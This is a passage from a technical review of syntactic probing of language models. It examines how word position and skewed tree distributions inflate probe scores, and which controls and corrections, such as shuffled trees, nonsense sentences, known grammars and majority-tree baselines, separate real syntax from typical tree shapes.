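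The random-tree control is a good test of memorisation but a poor test of the tree distribution's effect. If the random trees are uniform, a guess based only on word position has a correlation of about zero with them. On real EWT trees, a chain that links each word to the next has a correlation of 0.584. The probe leads the random-tree control by 0.60 but the chain by only 0.26, so linking neighbouring words is enough to achieve most of the apparent margin.

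Limisiewicz and Mareček describe the trees only as randomly generated. On layer 16, the random-tree probe shared 50 dimensions with the linear-distance probe, when about 18 would be expected by chance, which suggests that position may have been of some use. We can't tell from the overlap alone whether the method of generating trees favoured some positions or the probe used position to tell words apart while memorising.

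In any case, a probe that reads word position well scores higher on their measure of selectivity. They average the probe's correlations on real trees, word meanings and word positions, then subtract the average for random trees.

Shrinking the probe, a common remedy for memorisation, does not remove the tree-shape confound either. Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty that pushes the probe to use fewer dimensions. As intended, the strongest penalty reduced the correlation for random trees, from 0.222 to 0.155. It also reduced the correlation for real trees from 0.842 to 0.746, leaving 14 dimensions. The correlation for linear distance barely changed, falling from 0.979 to 0.970 with only 11 dimensions left. BERT-large encodes position so compactly that even a tiny probe can capture it. A very small probe may therefore rely more on typical tree shapes than a larger one does.

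### Trees from other sentences

A better control for the skew would shuffle real trees among sentences of the same length. "The dog chased a cat" might receive the tree of "It was a long day". The words would no longer help predict the tree, but each pair of positions would be linked exactly as often as before. The vectors would not change, so the probe could still recover positions from them. In the ten invented sentences, the majority tree would still match 33 of the 40 links after any shuffle.

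A probe trained and tested on exchanged trees, with new sentences for the test, would show how well the same kind of probe can score using only positional information in the same vectors. This baseline would have the same limits as the original probe, whereas the majority tree may score higher than any linear probe could from position alone.

Jiang ran a control of this kind on the bracket task, in which the probe predicts the nesting depth, from 0 to 10, after each bracket. Jiang reassigned each string's whole sequence of depths to another string and trained a new probe on the shuffled data. Its accuracy, averaged over repeated shuffles, was between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% from guessing by position alone. The probe trained on the correct depths reached 100%.

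Position helps because depth goes up or down by one with each bracket. After one bracket the depth must be 1, and after two it must be 0 or 2. If Jiang had used labels drawn uniformly at random, the expected score would have been one in eleven, or 9.1%, and the control would have missed 15 points that require no knowledge of the brackets. The shuffled control and the position-only guess also agreed on two other tasks.

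Exchanging trees would be messier with natural sentences. Jiang's strings all had the same length, whereas a treebank may have few long sentences of any given length to exchange trees between. Some exchanged trees would also be correct by chance, especially in short sentences. This is acceptable because a probe that predicts typical trees benefits from the same chance matches.

The control also leaves other shortcuts undetected. In another of Jiang's experiments, the probe had to identify which of two bracket types was the innermost one still open. Jiang chose places in the strings where position was no help, and guessing from position got 49.9%. But a probe that saw only how many brackets of each type had occurred got 75.5%. Exchanging the answers between strings would break their connection with these counts, so a control probe would score about 50% and the shortcut would look like knowledge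 of the structure. With sentences, a probe could similarly memorise which words usually attach to which, so exchanging trees would not replace a test for memorisation like Hewitt and Liang's.

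## Probe accuracy by word distance and by type of relation

Long links are the best test of syntax, but they are so rare that a probe can fail on them and still have a high UUAS.

Vigneaux and colleagues counted the links of each grammatical type in the Penn Treebank. The test set has 47,332 links. Of these, 4,548 join a determiner to its noun, as in "the dog", and about 90% of determiner links span three words or fewer. Only 372 join a verb to the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", and about one in ten of these spans 17 words or more. A probe that missed all 372 would lose only 0.8 points of UUAS.

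Long links are also rare in other languages. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, found a median link length of two words across treebanks of 13 languages. Only 6.7% of the links covered more than ten words, so a probe could miss all of them and still score 93%.

The average does limit how much of a score can come from linking neighbours. The chain gets 48.9% on the Penn Treebank, and BERT-base gets 81.5%. Even if its probe found every link between neighbours, it must also have found about 64% of the rest:

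(81.5 − 48.9) / (100 − 48.9) = 0.64

The chain includes none of these links. But many of them span only two or three words, such as the link between "a" and "flight" in "a morning flight", so results on long links could still be poor despite the 64%.

### Distance, depth and predictability

Diego-Simón and colleagues broke average probe accuracy down by word distance and type of relation. They trained two probes, the structural probe and the polar probe, on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from EWT. Both probes predict distances in the same way, but the polar probe is also trained so that the direction from one linked word's vector to the other's indicates the type of relation and which word is the head.

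Accuracy is the share of true links in the test sentences that also appeared in the predicted tree. It fell as the distance between the two words grew and as the head lay deeper in the tree. For heads ten links below the root, the probes did about as well as the raw vectors without a trained matrix. Surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a language model given the words before it, made little difference to accuracy.

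Distance, depth and surprisal may be related, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a classifier on all three to predict whether the polar probe would find a link. Distance and depth again mattered most.

These probes easily beat a baseline that adds a small random amount to the linear distance between two words. The resulting tree is roughly a chain, with each word linked to the next.

### Sentences that vary in distance or depth

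In ordinary text, long links differ from short ones in many ways besides length. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar and measured how often the probes found the link between a subject and its verb.

| Structure | Example | Effect of adding material |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Subject and verb move apart, with no noun between them |
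| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Subject and verb move apart, with other nouns between them |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Outer subjects and verbs move apart, while the innermost pair stays adjacent |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Later verbs lie deeper in the tree, but each stays next to its subject |

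In the sentences with adverbs, accuracy had fallen by about 40 percentage points by the time the subject and verb were three words apart. No other noun could be mistaken for the verb's subject, so the drop is good evidence that distance itself matters. But a probe that only produced the chain would have done worse, because its accuracy would have dropped from 100% to zero as soon as an adverb separated the two words. The probes therefore seem to favour links between neighbouring words but not to be limited to them.

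In centre-embedded sentences, nesting depth can increase without changing the distance between the innermost subject and its verb. In the example above, "fox" stays next to its verb, "protects", however many clauses surround them. Accuracy on this innermost pair still fell as the nesting increased. A preference for neighbours cannot explain the drop, because a chain linking each word to the next always includes this pair. The raw vectors did as well as the trained probes on these pairs, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the two words being adjacent.

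Within a centre-embedded sentence, the inner links are deeper than the outer ones but span fewer words. The probe scored higher on the inner links, so distance mattered more than depth. In right-branching sentences, where distance is constant, accuracy fell with depth but was higher for the first and last clauses than for the middle ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this to how people remember the beginning and end of a list best. Unfamiliarity may account for some of the depth effect, since sentences with three levels of nesting are rare in ordinary text and difficult even for people.

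### The noun next to the verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the subject is "keys", but "cabinet" is closer to the verb. The generated sentences include simpler versions of this structure, such as "some neighbours by some boys rest". On sentences with just one prepositional phrase, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than right ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree cannot contain a loop, so the extra link must replace a correct one, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found errors in the link between the preposition and its noun.

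BERT-large had this problem to a lesser degree. Its vectors for "rest" and "neighbours" can both contain information about how the two words are related, while in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B only the vector for "rest" can, because those models use causal attention.

The polar probe also made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural than when they differed, and when the verb did not agree with its subject. Guessing from word position would give the same tree in all these cases, so the probe must use information about grammatical number. People also have more trouble with nearby nouns when agreement is wrong, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial because the probe fails on sentences that people parse easily.

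*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* provides further evidence that probes respond to more than word distance. In both "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", the second subject is next to its verb and one link away from it in the parse tree. Yet in all 13 models, at most layers, the probe placed "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". Word distance cannot explain this gap, but the gap need not reflect clause structure either, because the two questions also use different words.

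### Accuracy for 42 relations

Vigneaux and colleagues used the structural probe on five models and calculated a separate UUAS for each of the 42 types of relation in their version of the Penn Treebank. With BERT-base, the easiest relations included fixed expressions such as "as well as" and the auxiliary verbs of passives. Links to adjectives ranked in the upper middle, and links to relative clauses and between coordinated words ranked lower. Adverbial clauses were near the bottom, along with parataxis, which joins loosely connected clauses, as in "I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer".

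The amount of training data does not explain this ranking. The training set has 7,448 links to passive auxiliaries, 6,210 to adverbial clauses and 1,643 for parataxis, yet adverbial clauses scored lowest of the three.

Vigneaux and colleagues then used regression to predict each relation's accuracy from three of its properties, giving more weight to relations with more links. For BERT-base, the result was

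accuracy = 1.045 − 0.252 × (mean log distance) + 0.163 × (spread of log distance) − 0.082 × (diversity of heads)

The spread is the standard deviation. The three properties explain 74% of the variation between relations (R² = 0.736).

With natural logarithms, doubling the length of every link in a relation would add 0.69 to the mean and leave the spread unchanged. Predicted accuracy would fall by 0.252 × 0.69, or about 17 percentage points. The spread has a positive effect because, among relations with the same mean, those with more varied lengths tend to have more short links, which are easy to find.

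The diversity of heads is an entropy, adjusted so that words with similar meanings or uses add less to it than unrelated words. Each additional bit of head diversity lowered predicted accuracy by about 8 points. Diversity among dependents had no comparable effect. The coefficients had the same signs in all five models, and R² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. The effect of spread was not statistically significant in ModernBERT.

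Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax, but it could also be a limitation of the probe. If a relation has only a few similar heads, the probe gets many training examples of each and can memorise how they behave. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found something similar when they trained a linear probe to label relations. It identified 85% of copulas in English, where the copula is almost always a form of "be", but only 65% in Japanese, where more words can fill the role and many of them also have others. A parser that could adjust the whole language model did better.

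### Relations that do not decay with distance

In all five models, accuracy averaged over relations fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Vigneaux and colleagues also fitted each relation with a curve in which accuracy falls in proportion to the logarithm of distance. Negations, copulas and auxiliaries followed their curves almost perfectly.

Complement clauses, as in "I think he needs cookies", cover the widest range of distances of any relation, but their accuracy hardly changed with distance. They scored in the middle of the ranking, while adverbial clauses scored near the bottom. Both relations usually link two verbs, and in both about one link in ten spans 17 words or more. The difference in accuracy suggests that the probe did not rely on position alone, because it should then have missed nearly all the long links in both.

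The probe must therefore find long complement links in some other way, though not necessarily through syntax. Many complement clauses in newspaper text depend on "said". A probe could learn to link "said" to the main verb of the reported clause, which would work about equally well at any distance. Scoring "said" separately from less common verbs would test this.

### Why longer links score worse

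Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the probes' bias toward linking neighbouring words partly to the skewed training trees. They also suggest that the language models may not encode syntax fully, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Long links may also be harder for any parser, including people. More than one of these explanations could be true.

The training trees encourage a probe to favour links between neighbouring words. At the Penn Treebank's average rate, about 49% of neighbouring word pairs in a twenty-word sentence are linked, but only 6% of other pairs are. Relying on position therefore reduces a probe's average error but worsens its predictions for the few distant pairs that are linked.

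The polar probe provides some evidence that the structural probe itself causes part of the drop in accuracy with distance. The two probes used the same vectors and training sentences, but the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance, so the vectors must contain some usable information about long links that the structural probe misses. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the polar probe relies less on superficial cues because it learned labels and directions.

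The language model's vectors also affect how well probes recover long links. Vigneaux and colleagues found that probes on deeper layers recovered these links better. They trained every layer's probe on the same trees, so the skew in those trees cannot explain the difference by itself. Deeper layers may represent long links better, or their probes may rely less on position, which Limisiewicz and Mareček found easiest to read in the lower layers.

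A probe's failure to find a link is poor evidence that the language model does not represent it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 models on pairs such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". They checked whether the structural probe linked "prints" to "aggravate", and whether the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. They used four difficult sets of sentences, two on agreement and two on links between words like "what" and a later verb. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two independent outcomes, each correct half the time, would match 50% of the time. A model might also choose the right verb form without representing the link, so these results do not prove that the vectors contain the links the probe missed.

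Long links may be harder in general. People find them harder to process, and *Inherent Dependency Displacement Bias of Transition-Based Algorithms* (2020) suggests that parsing algorithms might have similar trouble. But some parsers favour short links by design. *On the relation between dependency distance, crossing dependencies, and parsing* (2017) ran two common parsing algorithms with random choices on twenty-word sentences. The average link lengths were 2.44 and 2.06 words, compared with 7 for trees drawn uniformly at random. Errors by such parsers on long links may therefore reflect the algorithm more than the difficulty of the links.

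Müller-Eberstein and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between a linear probe and a parser that scores every possible pair of words. They trained both on the same treebanks, starting from the same multilingual BERT. The parser found 92.1% of all heads, compared with the probe's 69.7%. Both were less accurate on very long links, which supports the idea that these are harder in general. But the parser made fewer errors on them, so training on skewed trees does not make poor results on long links inevitable. However, the parser's training could adjust all of BERT's parameters, so it may have added information that the original vectors lacked. Training the same parser without changing BERT would show how much information those vectors already contained.

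General difficulty also cannot explain why the polar probe fails on sentences with one short prepositional phrase, because people understand these easily.

The step that builds the tree may also put some long links at a disadvantage. In "The cookies burned because I forgot them", removing the link between "burned" and "forgot" splits the tree into parts of three and four words. Eleven other pairs of words could reconnect the two parts, and four of these have a tree distance of 2. Removing the link between "The" and "cookies" instead leaves five other pairs, only one of which has a tree distance of 2. Even if the predicted distances had random errors of the same size everywhere, the link between the clauses would be more likely to be replaced by a wrong one. This is probably not the main reason adverbial clauses score so low, since complement clauses also join large parts of a sentence and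 score higher.

### Retraining without the skew

The most useful missing experiment would retrain the structural probe on data in which linear distance does not predict tree distance. Balancing only the test scores by distance would not be enough, because the probe would still have learned from skewed trees.

Adding more sentences with long links would not be enough either, because the structural probe trains on every pair of words, and most distant pairs have no link even in those sentences. It would be better to weight the pairs so that each tree distance has the same share of the total weight at every linear distance. Links between distant words would then count for much more. Some combinations of tree distance and linear distance are so rare that a few examples would have very large weights, so the experiment would need a lot of parsed text. Automatic parsers could provide it, and Agarwal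 and colleagues already train their probes on automatic parses.

If the retrained probe found many more long links in new sentences, the vectors must have contained the information, and the skewed training data must have kept the original probe from using it. Repeating the experiment on an untrained network would show how much of the gain came from memorised words. If the retrained probe did no better, the vectors might lack the information or encode it nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe with the same weighting could help distinguish these possibilities, though it would also be more able to learn to parse by itself.

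Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training on designed sentences instead. This could replace one skew with another. In every sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject is the second word and its verb is the last, so a probe could learn to link those two positions. "The mouse that the cat chases moves" would not reveal the problem, because the same rule works there. Right-branching sentences such as "The cat believes that the mouse moves" would be a better test, because the rule would wrongly link "cat" to "moves".

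## Test sentences designed to separate syntax from typical tree shapes

Designed sentences can also test a probe trained on ordinary text, but putting new words in the same trees does not lower the score of a probe that has only learned typical trees. To detect such a probe, a researcher has to either change the structure while keeping the words in the same positions or know exactly how often each tree occurs.

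### New words in the same trees

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell named their test after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, whose grammar is clear even though many of its words mean nothing. They took invented English words from a published database, used a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, and added regular English endings, which gave them 1,361 invented words in 2,377 forms. They then replaced words in the EWT test sentences whenever they had an invented word with the same detailed part of speech, such as a plural noun for a plural noun, and left words like "the" and "of" unchanged.

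They trained structural and perceptron probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both versions of 1,398 sentences. With the perceptron probe, the invented words lowered UUAS by an average of 15.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree in DSpr fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the chain's 0.584.

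The probes must therefore have used information about particular words. But because the trees are unchanged, the probes can still use the tree-distribution shortcut, and the drops don't show how much they gained from it.

On the altered sentences, BERT's perceptron probe still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline probe trained on context-free word vectors combined with BERT's position vectors. The baseline had every word's position, so it could also learn typical trees, and the skew is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. However, the altered sentences contain invented words, and part of the lead may come from the baseline handling them poorly.

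Invented words may also disturb the position information. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces and gives each piece its own position number. Suppose the third word of a sentence has four pieces and the others have one each. Counting from the first piece of the third word, the fourth word is four positions away and the first word is two. A probe that relies on position would still produce the chain, because the words are in the same order. But its ranking of distances would change, and its DSpr could fall. Some of the structural probe's drop in performance may therefore be unrelated to meaning.

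Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the language models, since the drops could reflect weak probes. They say a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) trains the language models themselves, with separate models for ordinary text and for text with randomly replaced content words, and tests each on its own kind of text. It measures how well the models predict text but does not probe them for trees.

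### Nonsense made of real words

A simpler way to avoid unfamiliar words is to build nonsense sentences from real words. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced a third or two thirds of the words in Penn Treebank sentences. Each replacement had occurred elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech and the same types of dependency links as the original word. One sentence became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group".

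Linear probes were trained to rebuild the constituency tree, including the phrase labels, from the vectors of neighbouring words. The table gives their labelled F1 scores. The random network has BERT's vectors for individual words but random weights in all the layers above them.

| Sentences used for training and testing | RoBERTa | BERT | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
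| One third of words replaced | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds of words replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

BERT's lead over the random network fell from 29.1 points to 24.9, so most of it does not depend on sensible combinations of words. Arps and colleagues note that even this drop may overstate the role of meaning, because the method sometimes produces ungrammatical strings such as "did rejected". When they trained the RoBERTa probe on sentences with two thirds of the words replaced, it scored 78.3 on the original sentences, 5.5 points more than on altered ones.

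The phrase shapes are the same in all three versions, and another experiment by Arps and colleagues suggests that probes exploit them. The probe receives the vectors of two words and predicts the type of the smallest phrase that contains both. It was more accurate when the words were further apart, because the answer is then usually a whole clause. It identified these cases partly from units in the input layer that encode position. A probe on RoBERTa was still 66.5% accurate with only the left-hand word's vector, compared with 40.8% with only the right-hand word's. The researchers had expected this difference because English trees branch right, which usually puts the left-hand word closer to the shared phrase. Replacing the words in a sentence would not weaken the cues from distance or right-branching.

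In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024) made more careful nonsense sentences in five languages. They replaced only content words and wrote extra rules for most of the languages, such as changing "a" to "an" in English where the next word requires it. "The service was friendly and fast" became "The interior was nuclear and fresh". Two annotators rated a sample of 39 English sentences and on average judged 78% of them grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that ignores dependency links. The substitution still changed only 59% of the verbs and 38% of all words and punctuation marks in English.

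Arps and colleagues then trained Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probe, which predicts directed and labelled links, on ordinary sentences and tested it on both versions. On a multilingual BERT, the share of words assigned the correct head fell by 3.2 to 7.3 points, depending on the language. On mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model, it fell by 5.4 to 12.6 points. Arps and colleagues attribute the difference to mGPT's causal attention.

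They ran the same test on BERT's input layer, where each vector depends only on the word and its position. The table shows the percentage of heads found for each of the two layers.

| Language | BERT, original | BERT, nonsense | Input layer, original | Input layer, nonsense | BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 19.8 → 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 28.6 → 28.3 |
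| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 27.8 → 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 34.7 → 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 28.8 → 28.9 |

BERT's lead hardly changed, and in German it grew. In the Jabberwocky study, BERT's lead in DSpr fell by half, but the baselines differ in how they respond to new words, which lower the score of a probe that has learned rules about particular words but cannot lower the majority tree's score. The two studies also used different scores and different kinds of nonsense.

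The input layer is also a useful baseline for the skew, because its vectors contain positions. In English, a probe on this layer still finds 28.6 points fewer heads than the probe on BERT's deeper layers. But the input-layer probe cannot adapt its guess to sentence length, as the majority tree does, because no word's input vector depends on how many words follow. BERT's deeper layers could contain that information, so typical trees may still account for part of their lead.

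In English, the size of the drop depends heavily on how the nonsense sentences are made. When Arps and colleagues chose replacement words by part of speech and language-specific rules alone, ignoring dependency links, the share of heads found fell by 8.2 points, to 66.0%, instead of by 3.8 points. This looser method puts verbs into sentences they do not fit, for example by giving an object to a verb that cannot take one. In German, the choice of method made a difference of only 1.3 points.

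### Same positions, different structure

Comparing two sentences within a single probe is a more direct way to deal with the skew. Suppose the predicted distance between two words is the sum of a typical distance for their positions, m, and a part that depends on the structure of the sentence, s. If two sentences have the same length and the two words are in the same positions in both, the typical distance cancels:

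(m + s₁) − (m + s₂) = s₁ − s₂

Diego-Simón and colleagues used a similar idea in their generated sentences when they added nesting around a subject and verb that stayed adjacent.

The comparison of "him eat" with "he ate" in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* works this way. It is part of a larger experiment in which Chen and Chin (2026) measured the predicted distance between the second subject and its verb in 1,000 sets of three questions. They tested 13 GPT-style models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the range of the models' median differences from the first type of question, counting only layers where the difference was significant.

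| Clause | Example | Positions of subject and verb | Change in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 5 and 6 | – |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 5 and 6 | −0.10 to −0.29 |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 5 and 7 | +0.08 to +0.31 |

The true tree distance is 1 in all three question types. The probes predict about 2 to 3 in the bare questions, so the differences are fairly small. Only the comparison between bare and finite questions keeps the two words in the same positions. In the infinitival question, "to" separates them, so a probe that measured only word distance would also predict a larger number.

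Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation for the finite result based on phase theory, a proposal in linguistics that grammar builds a sentence in units and completes each one before moving on. A finite clause such as "he ate" is one of these units. They suggest that language models represent words within the same completed unit as closer together.

A simpler explanation is that the probe could have learned from EWT how "he" and "him" are typically used. In ordinary English, "he" is usually the subject of a verb that comes soon after it, while "him" usually depends on an earlier word. The probe could therefore place "he" closer to the next verb without any information about clauses. Typical distances would then depend on the pronoun's form as well as its position, so they would not cancel. Three of the seven second subjects in the study, such as "the student", would have the same form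 as objects. If the effect were equally strong for those three, pronouns could not be the explanation.

Chen and Chin ran a second comparison to rule out effects of the main verb. They used "expect" in both the finite question ("What did she expect he ate?") and the infinitival one. The subject and verb were further apart in the infinitival question in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. But this comparison brings back the difference in word distance. When they compared the finite questions with "expect" to bare questions, which have the same positions, the median difference was negative in nine models and positive in four. This mixed result is hard to interpret because the main verbs differ again and "expect" does not typically take a finite clause.

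Another experiment avoids both problems by changing the model's internal state instead of the sentence. Chen and Chin ran a model on an infinitival question, replaced its vector for "expect" in an early layer with the vector for a verb like "think" from a finite question, and applied the probe to a later layer. They also did the reverse. The words and their positions stay the same, so neither word distance nor the form of the pronoun can explain a change in the predicted distance.

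If the clause type matters, the vector for "think" should bring the subject and verb closer together, and the reverse swap should move them apart. Both happened in 10 of the 13 models, while in the other three the vector for "think" moved the two words further apart. Swapping verbs of the same type had smaller effects in no consistent direction. Chen and Chin also predicted the opposite changes in the distance between "what" and the second subject, and 8 of the 13 models matched all the predictions.

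This is good evidence that the probes respond to something other than position in most of these models. It is weaker than it looks from the counts, because for each result Chen and Chin took the largest significant shift among up to three neighbouring layers, without requiring the other layers to show the same effect. The sentences are also all English questions of one kind.

Comparisons within a probe cannot measure how much of its DSpr or UUAS comes from typical trees, because the subtraction removes that part. Most of a probe's score could come from typical trees even if it also shows a small, real effect of clause structure.

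### Sentences from a known grammar

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suggest training probes on artificial treebanks with as few statistical biases as possible. One way to build them is to generate the sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a list of rules for building phrases, each with a probability. A tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it, so a researcher can calculate how often each tree occurs at a given length instead of estimating it from a limited treebank.

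Take an invented grammar in which a phrase is either a noun (probability 0.5), an adjective followed by a phrase (0.4), or a phrase followed by an adverb (0.1). It produces three kinds of three-word phrase:

| Example | Share of three-word phrases | Right-branching tree | Left-branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| free online lessons | 64% | 64% | 0% |
| free lessons online | 32% | 16% | 16% |
| lessons online today | 4% | 0% | 4% |

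The best guess without reading the words is the right-branching tree, which is correct 80% of the time. Reading the words raises the best possible accuracy to only 84%, because "free lessons online" is ambiguous. A probe can reach 80%, which might look impressive, by learning only the typical tree. The entropy of the tree is 0.72 bits before reading the words and 0.32 bits afterwards. An ordinary treebank gives only an estimate of the first figure and no direct way to calculate the second.

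For larger grammars, *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (2023) estimates how much uncertainty about the tree remains once the words are known. It samples trees from the grammar, calculates each tree's probability given its sentence, and averages the negative logarithms. The study used random grammars, adjusted so that sentence lengths resembled those in the Penn Treebank. Grammars with more rules per phrase type were expected to be more ambiguous. The study trained transformers to parse these sentences and did not probe a language model. Sampling would also solve the majority tree's problem with long sentences, since a grammar can generate as many 40-word sentences as the counts require.

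Small grammars produce sentences much simpler than real language, so in *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. They generated 7.5 million sentences from it and trained small language models on them. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest perplexity a model could achieve (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts words). For predicting hidden words, this limit was 63.9, and their best model reached 71.1.

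Jumelet and Zuidema also trained a probe, but only for parts of speech. It reached about 90% accuracy on words absent from its training data, so it cannot have succeeded by memorising each word's usual label. A probe for trees would have allowed an exact comparison with the best position-only guess.

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) comes closer to such a comparison. It trained probes to predict the probability that each run of words in a sentence forms a phrase. The correct values come from the inside-outside algorithm, which adds up the probabilities of all the trees the grammar allows for that sentence. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with these values, including on sentences unlike those used in training.

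A high correlation could still come partly from typical tree shapes. In a right-branching grammar, a run of words that ends at the last word of the sentence is more likely to be a phrase, whatever the words are. For standard pre-trained models, the study reports separate correlations for runs of different lengths, which controls for length but not for position. With a known grammar, one could calculate the average probability for each pair of start and end positions and check how well those averages alone predict the correct values.

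A designer can also remove the skew entirely. If the only rules are that a phrase consists of two phrases or a single word, every binary tree over n words uses the first rule n − 1 times and the second n times. All trees over n words are then equally likely, so guessing the right-branching tree is no better than guessing the left-branching one. The words would have to indicate the structure, for example through markers that open and close phrases. Otherwise, even a perfect parser could only guess. The resulting language would be very unlike English. Even Jumelet and Zuidema's much more realistic sentences lost some of the patterns of real text. The same kind of model had a perplexity of 41.1 when trained on the original sentences, compared with 71.1 when trained on theirs, even though it had far less of the original text to train on.

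### Probe scores and grammatical judgments

If a probe's score measures how well a language model represents syntax, models with higher scores should make better grammatical judgments. Whether they do matters for many studies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of work on syntax in language models, includes 147 studies that use probes.

Besides testing single links, Agarwal and colleagues compared overall scores across their 32 models, which have up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs (pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar). A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also trained a structural probe and two other syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank, chose the best layer for each model, and measured how many links the probes found in the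 grammatical sentences.

None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the structural probe, the adjusted R² was 0.049 and the p-value was 0.117. Of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, only anaphor agreement (choices such as "herself" over "himself") had a significant relationship with a syntactic probe.

Agarwal and colleagues are sceptical of that exception because of a fourth probe, which they trained on a task unrelated to syntax. They trained it to predict how similar two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. Its results significantly predicted the models' accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single correlation between a probe and one area of grammar is weak evidence.

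They also looked at individual sentences. If the probe and the model's judgment depend on the same representation, UUAS should be higher for sentences in pairs the model gets right. This was true for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

These results would be expected if typical trees accounted for much of a probe's score. Differences between models would then partly reflect how easily word position can be read from their vectors, which may be unrelated to choosing the right verb form. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a probe that tends to link neighbouring words would link "vase" to "aggravate" whichever verb form the model rated more probable. BLiMP's sentences also come from templates, so the trees within a set are often alike. A probe that relied on position would have nearly the same UUAS on most of them, whether or not the model got the pair right.

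But the results have other possible explanations. UUAS counts every link in a sentence, and most links are irrelevant to the point of grammar being tested. As with single links, the models might also encode syntax nonlinearly or rely on some shortcut in their judgments. Agarwal and colleagues had to calculate sentence probabilities differently for GPT-style and BERT-style models, which could obscure a relationship across all 32 models.

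The study is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and accuracy on BLiMP, but with 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level.

Repeating the analysis using only the links that the majority tree misses would be more informative than subtracting the majority tree's score from each model's UUAS. If typical trees had been hiding a relationship, the share of those missed links that a probe finds should predict a model's grammatical judgments better than UUAS does. Subtraction would leave the correlation unchanged, because all the models process the same sentences and every score would fall by the same amount.

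## Correcting a probe score for the skew

The simplest corrections need only two scores on the same test sentences: the probe's and that of a guess based on position alone. More informative corrections need the predicted trees, a second probe or a different split of the treebank.

### The lead over the majority tree

The first step is to subtract the majority tree's score from the probe's. This works best when done separately for each sentence length, because the trees of short sentences are easy to guess. A two-word sentence has only one possible tree, so a treebank with many two-word sentences raises every score without testing the probe.

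The same lead means different things over different baselines. In the ten invented five-word sentences, the majority tree gets 82.5% of the links, so no probe can lead it by more than 17.5 points. Dividing the lead by the available room gives the share of the baseline's error that the probe removes:

(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A probe with a UUAS of 85% removes 2.5/17.5, or 14%, of the error left by the majority tree, which scores 82.5%. Measured against the 40% expected if all trees were equally likely, the same probe removes 45/60, or 75%, of the error, so reporting only the second figure would make the probe look much better.

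On EWT, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell reported a lead of 0.078 in DSpr for BERT. The majority tree scores at least as high as the chain's 0.584, so this lead is at least 19% of the gap between the majority tree and a perfect score. With invented words, the lead of 0.037 is at least 9% of the gap. Because DSpr is a correlation, these percentages show how far the score moved towards its maximum and can't be read as shares of links.

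The formula treats 100% as the best possible score. In the invented grammar of three-word phrases, where the right-branching guess scored 80% and a perfect reader 84%, the perfect reader would remove only 20% of the remaining error. If the best possible score is known, it should replace the 1 in the denominator. For a real treebank, the agreement between two annotators would give a rough estimate of that score.

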